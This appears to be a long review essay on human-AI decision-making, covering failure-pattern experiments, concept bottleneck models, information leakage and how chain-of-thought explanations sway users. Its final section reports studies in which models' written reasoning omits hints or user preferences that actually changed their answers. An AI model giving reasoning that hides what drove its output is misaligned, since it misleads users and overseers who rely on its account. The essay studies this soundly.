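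*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if a person's errors and an AI's errors are too closely correlated, no rule based on their confidence can make the pair outperform its better member. It also reports that human–AI teams perform worse than their best member in 70% of studies.

In many jobs a formula is not an option, because a person such as a judge or doctor has to make the final decision. Trusting the AI at the right times may then add little if the person and the AI know much the same things. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found that its methods for improving trust raised performance only about 3–4% above the person or the AI alone, partly because there were few cases that only one of them could get right. When their knowledge does differ, training may help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research suggesting that teams are more likely to benefit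 if their members learn about each other's strengths and weaknesses.

### A bidding experiment with a different result

Anthis and colleagues expected a penalty for strange mistakes, but their main measure did not show one. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams. They would write the instructions themselves and earn $0.50 if the tool drew the diagram correctly.

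The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which gives people a reason to bid what the chance to use the tool is worth to them. A participant names the most they would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, they pay the drawn price rather than their bid and can use the tool. Otherwise they pay nothing and cannot use it.

Suppose a participant thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success, so using it is worth $0.25 to them. Their best bid is $0.25. If they bid $0.35, they may have to pay $0.30 for it. If they bid $0.15, they may miss the chance to buy it for $0.20.

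People bid $0.27 on average after seeing the tool fail once, $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. Those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty, and one of $0.02 or $0.03 would still fit the data. The study was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about $0.05 between easy and hard failures, but even four extra failures in ten lowered bids by only $0.06. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have lowered their bid by $0.20, from $0.45 after one failure in ten to $0.25 after five. Actual bids may have fallen less because people disliked risking money or doubted their own instructions.

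Other measures in the study hint at a penalty for easy failures. Participants answered questions before and after about how useful they expect AI to be, and the change in their answers was less favourable after easy failures than after hard ones. That result was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

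### Why the two studies might differ

People may have changed how they planned to use the tool without changing their average bid. Someone who learns that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and these changes could cancel out in the main comparison, which averages over all eight diagrams. In the advice experiment, people instead decided on each question whether to believe the aid.

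The mistakes may also have felt different to the two groups. Participants in the advice experiment had just answered each question themselves, so a strange mistake contradicted something they were sure of, while the people bidding for the diagram tool had only watched it work. By 2026 many of the bidders had probably also heard that AI fails at simple things, which would fit the result for people who rarely follow the subject. Participants in the 2022 experiment were told only that the aids were a computer program.

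Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation. They distinguish between whether an AI's limits match what a user already expects, which they call alignment, and whether those limits are clear, meaning that the user is certain where they lie. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. Limits that match expectations are easier to learn from a few examples, but users can also learn unexpected ones if the pattern is easy to see.

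In the diagram experiment, the pattern was easy to see whether the failures were on the simple or the complex diagrams. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so the failures were grouped at one end. In the advice experiment, the questions came in random order, and the anti-human-like aid's failures had no visible feature in common. To spot the pattern, a participant would have had to realise that the aid failed on the questions most other people found easiest.

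An older experiment shows that people can learn when an AI fails even if its failures have nothing to do with what humans find difficult. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked people to check objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for declining, so accepting paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. They had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

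In one version Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One participant first rejected small red circles, then small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour did not matter. People did worse when the failures followed a more complicated rule. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of people making the best choice stayed near 50%. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless answers, so their results probably overstate how easily people learn.

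Users' trust may depend more on whether an AI's mistakes follow a clear pattern than on whether they resemble human mistakes. If so, developers could win trust with an AI that is right where people go wrong, as long as its own failures follow a rule that users can see. Anthis and colleagues expect hidden patterns of failure to reduce reliance more than unexpected ones do, but they have not yet tested this. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate AI may sometimes be better if people can learn where it fails.

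## Do models built from human concepts improve trust and decisions?

Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study had to work out over many rounds where Marvin failed. A concept bottleneck model might make such failures easier to spot, because it shows which human-named features it has detected in each case. Someone who sees that a feature is wrong has a specific reason to doubt the answer. They can also correct the feature, which researchers call an intervention, and see whether the answer changes.

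### From photograph to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it this name. The model works in two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The first stage, g, is usually a large neural network that turns the photograph into a list of concept values, c. The second stage, f, turns those values into the answer, y, and is often just a weighted sum. The second stage receives only the concept values, not the photograph, so the concepts are a bottleneck that all the information it uses must pass through.

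Suppose a model tells two species of sparrow apart using two concepts, each worth 1 if the model detects it and 0 if not. "Warm eyebrow" has a weight of +1.5 and "striped chest" a weight of −2.0 (the weights are invented). The model adds up the weights of the concepts it detects to get a score s, then converts the score into a probability that the bird belongs to the first species:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

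A bird has both features, but the model fails to detect the stripes. The score is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82, so the model predicts the first species. A user notices the stripes and switches that concept on. The score becomes 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the model predicts the second species. The user only had to see whether the chest had stripes and didn't need to know anything about sparrows.

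To train such a model, developers need examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. They can train the two stages independently, so that the second learns from the true concept labels. They can train them in sequence, so that the second learns from the first stage's output, mistakes included. Or they can train both jointly to minimise

total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

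where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is small, the model can improve its answers by distorting its concepts.

### The cost in accuracy

A model might be less accurate if it has to base its predictions only on a list of concepts. Koh and colleagues tested this by having models grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identify 200 bird species in photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

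| Model | Average error in arthritis grade (scale of 0–3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. But when the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the concept models got 48% to 50% of the birds wrong, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

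Koh and colleagues also found that corrections made the models more accurate. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with their true values cut the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But the researchers simulated these corrections using the labels in the data, so the simulated user never overlooked a mistake or introduced a new one. They said human studies would be needed to show a benefit for real radiologists.

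### Sorting emails and sparrows with real users

The largest such study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), included two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they sorted photographs of two sparrow species, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each model had six concepts.

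Each participant judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten. One group had no help, a second saw only the model's answer, a third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on and off.

| Help from the model | Emails right | Birds right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
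| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Both tasks give good evidence that people did better with concepts than with no help. The evidence that adding concepts to an answer helps more than the answer alone is weak, because the three groups with help did not differ significantly from each other in either task. In the bird task, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but that does not show that they did better than the group that saw only answers.

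Anyone who copied every answer would have scored 80%. The groups with concepts scored two or three percentage points higher. By contrast, participants in the advice experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues seem to have done worse than their aids.

### When the model was wrong

Concepts ought to help most when the model is wrong, since a missing concept can reveal the mistake. This seems to have happened with the emails. People who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of the emails the model misjudged, against 55% for those who saw only the answer. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The overall averages imply that both groups got about 87% right when the model was right, so the concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, as appropriate trust requires.

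The birds show a different pattern. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the published averages.

| Help from the model | Birds right when the model was right | Birds right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 89% | 60% |

All three kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with help seem to have done worse than those without it, and fixed concepts did not seem to prevent this. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, and each participant saw only two birds that the model got wrong. Still, the two experiments' results went in different directions, which we would not expect if concepts reliably exposed the model's mistakes.

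The email experiment may understate what people can do with such a model. Bogani and colleagues removed senders' addresses and other clues that were not among the model's concepts, so that participants could not rely on them instead of the concepts. At work, people often have information that the model lacks, and using it is one of the main ways they catch the model's errors.

### The third who never made a correction

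About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the birds). Those who did mostly made sensible changes. As a whole, the people who could adjust concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected bird concepts and 5% of the others, compared with 22% and 9% for the emails. Most of the model's concept errors therefore went uncorrected, which Koh and colleagues' simulation did not account for.

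Correcting a concept did not make people more accurate with the emails. With the birds, they were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never made a correction, average accuracy with the adjustable bird model rose from 83% to 86%, only just significantly higher than the 79% with the answer alone (p = 0.049).

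This comparison has a self-selection problem. The people who made corrections may have been more motivated, as Bogani and colleagues acknowledge. The answer-only group must also have included unmotivated people, but nobody could identify and exclude them. By the published averages, the 30 people who never made a correction got about 77% right, close to the answer-only group's 79%.

Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation is the full explanation, because excluding the same kind of people did not improve the email results. But effort may help more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails, because a careful participant can check a sparrow's photograph against the list of features, while the features of an email are debatable. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. A fairer test would require a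 randomly chosen half of the participants to check every concept before answering.

The bird experiment also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained were probably unusually attentive, so the results may understate how much the model helped.

Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and users engage with them. All three conditions are plausible, but the sparrows were both less familiar than the emails and easier to describe, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

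### Trust in the model

The participants with help also rated their trust in the model on eight questions. Neither showing concepts nor letting people adjust them significantly increased overall trust in either experiment. Participants who could adjust the concepts were more confident than unaided participants in their own answers about the birds (a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but not about the emails.

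One rating fell when the researchers excluded participants who never made a correction. The remaining participants were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 for emails, against 4 in the answer-only group, and 4 for birds, against 5. Bogani and colleagues suggest that working with the concepts may have undermined trust in the model's abilities. Self-selection could also explain the difference, since people who doubt a model have more reason to correct it. A lower rating is not necessarily a bad result, because someone who has just corrected the model has good reason to think a novice could do as well.

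Visible mistakes in the concepts may also lead people to reject right answers. Bogani and colleagues looked at birds the model had classified correctly despite getting some concepts wrong. With each extra concept error, people who could not adjust the concepts seemed less likely to accept the answer, while people who could adjust them showed no such drop. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the drop itself was not, and the researchers had not planned to test either. If the effect is real, people may be less likely to reject a whole answer over a small mistake when they can correct it.

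### Twelve dermatologists and a card game

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs, deciding whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The doctors saw the model's answer and its concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could adjust each concept with a slider. The model was right on 70% of the photographs.

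Experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they did not intervene, and with its original answer 65.6% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, and conclude that experts who did not intervene trusted the model too much, because they agreed with it more often than it was right. They also conclude that interventions brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. They describe this as a comparison between people, but the margins of error suggest that it compares diagnoses, about 88 made without an intervention and 32 made after one.

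However, agreement is a poor measure of trust. An expert who diagnosed every photograph correctly without looking at the model's output would agree with this model 70% of the time, which would count as perfectly calibrated trust by Furby and colleagues' standard.

High agreement need not mean overtrust either. The doctors were right 78% of the time. If they would have done equally well without the model's advice, they would have agreed with it on about 61% of the photographs by chance, provided their errors were unrelated to the model's. They could have agreed on up to 92% if both tended to err on the same photographs.

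The lower agreement after interventions may also be explained by the reverse of what Furby and colleagues propose, because a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to start moving the sliders. The seven doctors who intervened at some point were right 78.6% of the time and the five who never did were right 78.0% of the time, so there is no sign in their accuracy of better calibration.

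The doctors' changes maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy but did not generally improve the model's diagnosis. Only 14 of their 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis. Some adjustments were meant to test how the model would respond, not to correct it. Furby and colleagues also suspect that the model gave weight to different concepts from those the doctors considered important. If so, its concepts matched the doctors' better than its reasoning did, and correcting the concepts would not fix the reasoning.

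In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Some people had a model that was about 99% accurate, and others had one that was about 81% accurate. Showing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85% to 91% with the better model and from 78% to 81% with the worse one. The improvement across both models was significant on a one-sided test.

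Letting people adjust the concepts brought no significant further gain, and more than half of those who could adjust them never did. People agreed with the model on 87% of moves where they had adjusted something and 77% of other moves. Furby and colleagues warn that adjusting concepts can therefore lead non-experts to trust the model too much. With only 13 people in each of eight groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

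### When a concept's name is misleading

A user who corrects a model's value for "striped chest" assumes that the value depends on stripes on the chest. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, checked this by mapping which parts of a photograph affected each concept. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not seem to depend on the leg. They caution that such maps may not suit concept bottleneck models.

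This may be partly because every bird of a species has the same labels in the bird data, so a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled "striped chest". A model can do well on such labels by recognising the species and inferring what its chest looks like. An earlier paper by Furby and colleagues, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), argues that labelling each photograph separately avoids these errors. Bogani and colleagues avoided them in their experiment by choosing photographs that showed all six features and checking the labels by hand.

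Information leakage is a different problem, and it can occur even when the labels are right. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". They had removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. The concepts should have been useless, but the model was right 69% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing.

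The model could tell odd digits from even ones because its concept values were probabilities. Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others do, and the second stage learned to use these small differences. A user who read that the model had based its answer on "is it a 4?" would be misled about how it worked.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage mathematically. One of the two kinds they describe occurs when

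I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the value the model computes for it, and Y is the right answer. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the digit example, the right side is zero because a concept that is always "no" carries no information, but the left side is clearly above zero. The other kind of leakage is between concepts.

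Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. During training, the model may learn to raise its value for tumour grade slightly when the image suggests that the cancer has spread. A doctor who replaces that value with the true grade also removes the information about spread, and the recommendation may get worse for reasons the doctor cannot see. Similarly, removing a biased concept may not remove the bias, because other concepts may still carry the same information.

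The training method strongly affects how much extra information leaks through a model's concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee x-ray models that each used only one of the ten concepts. Predicting from the true value of a single concept would give an average error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single concept must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Independently trained models did about as well as the true concept would. Bogani and colleagues used independent training, so their second stage could not learn to use leaked information.

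### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because developers can rarely list every concept that matters. A model for classifying animals that has no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the answer in some other way. Without any leakage, a model with missing concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it.

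The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the listed concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the model that a user changes during an intervention. A doctor could then correct the tumour grade without deleting the hint about spread. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises the model during training for wrong answers it gives when all its concepts have their true values.

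In one test, two models classified birds using 22 concepts. The first used only those concepts and was right 48% of the time. The second also used 500 unlabelled values and was right 73% of the time. Both detected the concepts about equally well, and corrections still improved the second model's answers. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five values with the most weight for each species, almost as many as two non-leaky models trained from different starting points (4.5).

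Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. But the five largest weights do not show how much the 500 unlabelled values contribute together. Their contribution must be large, because accuracy rises by 25 percentage points when the model has them. In many of the extra cases the model gets right, the unlabelled values probably changed the prediction, and a user reading the 22 concepts would not know.

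The paper replies that a model without leakage also cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This seems to confuse having a poor basis for a prediction with being unable to show that basis. If the second stage receives only a yes or no for each of 22 concepts, those 22 values completely determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong, so the model can still show users what its answer is based on.

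The choice therefore depends on what the user needs. Someone identifying birds for fun will prefer the model that is right 73% of the time, but a user who has to check individual answers needs to know when an answer was not based on the listed concepts. When the second stage is a weighted sum, a program could warn the user by showing how much of the score came from unlabelled values. Espinosa Zarlenga evaluated the models with technical measures and did not test them with users, so the study does not show whether people would notice or understand such a warning.

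### How many concepts can people use?

Longer lists of concepts would reduce the need for leakage, but people struggle to use them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. The program used these marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, such as a bedroom, and the participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example photographs of each scene instead of concepts.

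| What people saw | Concepts present that people recognised | Typical time per photograph | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example photographs | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of the concepts present. They predicted the model's answer little better than people who had seen only examples. For the groups with concepts, the last column is calculated on the assumption that people chose the highest-scoring scene. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked separately how many concepts an explanation should use, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The participants knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for a fault might accept longer lists.

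Many concept-based methods use far more than 32 concepts. The original bird model used 112 and, with independent training, identified the species correctly 76% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga's non-leaky model used 22 and was correct 48% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in other ways, but it suggests that a list short enough for people to use can be too short for a difficult task. Bogani and colleagues chose six concepts to limit mental effort, which was enough to separate two species but would not be enough for 200.

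A model could use a long list of concepts internally and show users only those that matter most for each photograph. Users would have less to read, but they could not correct mistakes in the hidden concepts. If the model failed to detect an important feature, it might also leave that feature off the displayed list.

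## Can reasoning that sounds human win trust it does not deserve?

Users of a concept bottleneck model can see at least part of what its answer depends on. Many language models instead write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language leading up to the answer, but nothing guarantees that the answer depends on those steps. The steps can be plausible without being faithful, and readers may trust them because they sound like a person working through a problem.

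### Why a familiar explanation persuades

Familiar words and steps are easy to follow, and people may take that ease as a sign that the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that people who don't engage closely with an explanation may judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, describe a 1978 experiment in which people agreed to a request more often when it came with a reason, almost regardless of whether the reason made sense. When agreeing had more serious consequences, people paid attention and sensible reasons were more persuasive.

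Agreeing with a conclusion may also make people less likely to check the reasons for it. Someone who already thinks an act was wrong has little reason to examine an argument that it was wrong. The dermatologists' eye movements in the melanoma follow-up are tentative evidence of this.

### Early experiments

Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to mark tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a program's help. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the four words that had most influenced its answer, four random words, or nothing. Highlighting never raised people's reported trust and sometimes lowered it.

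People's behaviour did not match these ratings. The most accurate program made about one mistake in 15 tweets. When it highlighted the words it had used, people switched from the right label to the program's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 17% for random words and 6% for no highlighting. These figures are imprecise because each group had only roughly 30 people, but they suggest that a faithful explanation can mislead. If a program flags a friendly tweet because of a swear word, highlighting that word shows the program's actual reason, which also looks like a good one. The random words looked odd, so the experiment did not test explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

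Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the exam questions.

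Explaining the AI's answer helped participants when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the exam, but more accurate on the book reviews. Most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were on cases that participants found easy, so they may have learned to doubt the AI. Overall, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

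Some participants saw phrases that one of the researchers had highlighted by hand. With the beer reviews, 53% of them called the explanations useful, compared with 38% of those who saw phrases picked by software. The hand-picked phrases did not make participants significantly more accurate.

### The same test with language models

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with explanations written by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They showed 308 Americans AI answers to factual questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column shows the average of people's accuracy when the AI was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

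| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. People who saw only an explanation did slightly worse than chance.

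In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how seeing a model's chain of thought affects whether people accept its answers. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its reasoning. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw the reasoning accepted 75% of correct answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer, but both groups accepted 54% of wrong ones. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct.

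On problems where participants found the reasoning helpful, they showed almost no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, compared with about 53% and 22% when they did not find the reasoning helpful. These percentages are calculated from the published figures. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

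Participants were also poor judges of how the AI had reached an answer. Another group read an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. In 83% of cases, this group said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for DeepSeek R1's own reasoning.

### Do people notice when the reasoning is flawed?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in moral reasoning written by GPT-4V, an older model that can interpret images. They showed each of 800 American crowd workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a chain of thought ending in a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

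The researchers left some reasoning chains sound. In others they removed an important step (an omission), made one step conflict with another (a contradiction), or added a detail that was not in the picture or text (a hallucination). They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hesitant versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones. Half of the verdicts matched the label that human annotators had given the situation.

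Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

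About 60% of participants missed an omission, and about a third missed a contradiction or hallucination. Those who missed an error trusted the system nearly as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Everyday users probably miss more errors, since nobody asks them to look for any.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82). Participants trusted the system more when contradictory reasoning led to the verdict that matched the label (3.10) than when sound reasoning led to the opposite verdict (1.97).

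People who disagreed with the verdict seem to have been readier to report an error, but little or no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. When the verdict did not match the label, 82% of participants reported the contradiction, compared with 55% when it did. But false alarms about sound reasoning were also more common, at 27% compared with 4%. The difference in reporting rates between contradictory and sound reasoning was therefore about the same in both cases, at 55 and 51 percentage points. Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreement causes inattention, but a reader who agrees with the verdict will still let more errors through.

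Tone had a smaller effect. Participants reported an error in 50% of hesitant chains, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones, and their agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include chains with no errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that participants also missed more real errors when the tone was confident.

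Omissions are also common in practice. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning that six newer models wrote, although some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to state.

### How often written reasoning leaves out what mattered

Readers could, at least in principle, see the planted errors on the page. Written reasoning can also look flawless but leave out what produced the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

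In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the share of cases in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer had the lowest rate, at 35.5%.

Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), looked for hint-related words in 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of the responses, such words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. These figures are rough because words like "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons.

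Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied a subtler influence. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. The measure was

unstated tailoring = f × (1 − v)

Here f is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and v is the share of those answers in which the decision to follow it is stated in the reasoning. If half of the answers follow the preference and the decision is stated in 60% of those, unstated tailoring is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

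In all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The decision also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Some of the apparent tailoring may be coincidence, because each preference had two sides and answers followed the user's side only 43–58% of the time, about as often as chance would produce.

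Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models often wrote justifications for answers that seemed to come from unstated biases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in the written steps but still give the right answer without mentioning a correction, so anyone who followed the steps would get a different answer.

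*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) examined logic problems solved by models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5. In a set of 91 cases where a model correctly answered that a conclusion could not be proved, only 11% of the explanations named the missing fact.

### Why reading the reasoning is not enough

Readers see only one version of the answer and cannot tell what would have changed it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a short computer program that picks random whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain the code, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts. A programmer could find the mistake by checking the arithmetic,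 but nothing in the reply showed that the names had caused it.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI three such tools and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better than when it saw only the conversation.

Unfaithful reasoning matters less when readers can check the argument on its merits. A valid proof shows that its conclusion is true, however the model found it. But when a model recommends hiring one applicant over another, it may list true and relevant strengths of the applicant it chose. It could have made an equally good list for the other applicant, so the list does not show why the model chose as it did.

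### Remedies for overreliance

One response is to test explanations instead of only reading them. Karvonen and colleagues do this automatically by editing the prompt, running the model 30 times and measuring whether its behaviour changes. A full investigation costs about $1–2, which is cheap for a developer but too expensive for every chat reply. They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved even on new kinds of prompt. The study did not test whether any of this helps users decide what to believe.

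A second model can also check the reasoning for errors. In the study by Park and colleagues, six models found 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound reasoning chains. Users who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the checker's warnings.

There is some evidence that it helps to show people how uncertain an AI is. In the experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Every group with AI help saw the score, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from it. Some participants used the score to decide when to follow the AI, usually with a threshold of 80% or higher. Hesitant wording had a much smaller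 effect in the moral reasoning study, where it raised error reports by three percentage points over neutral wording.

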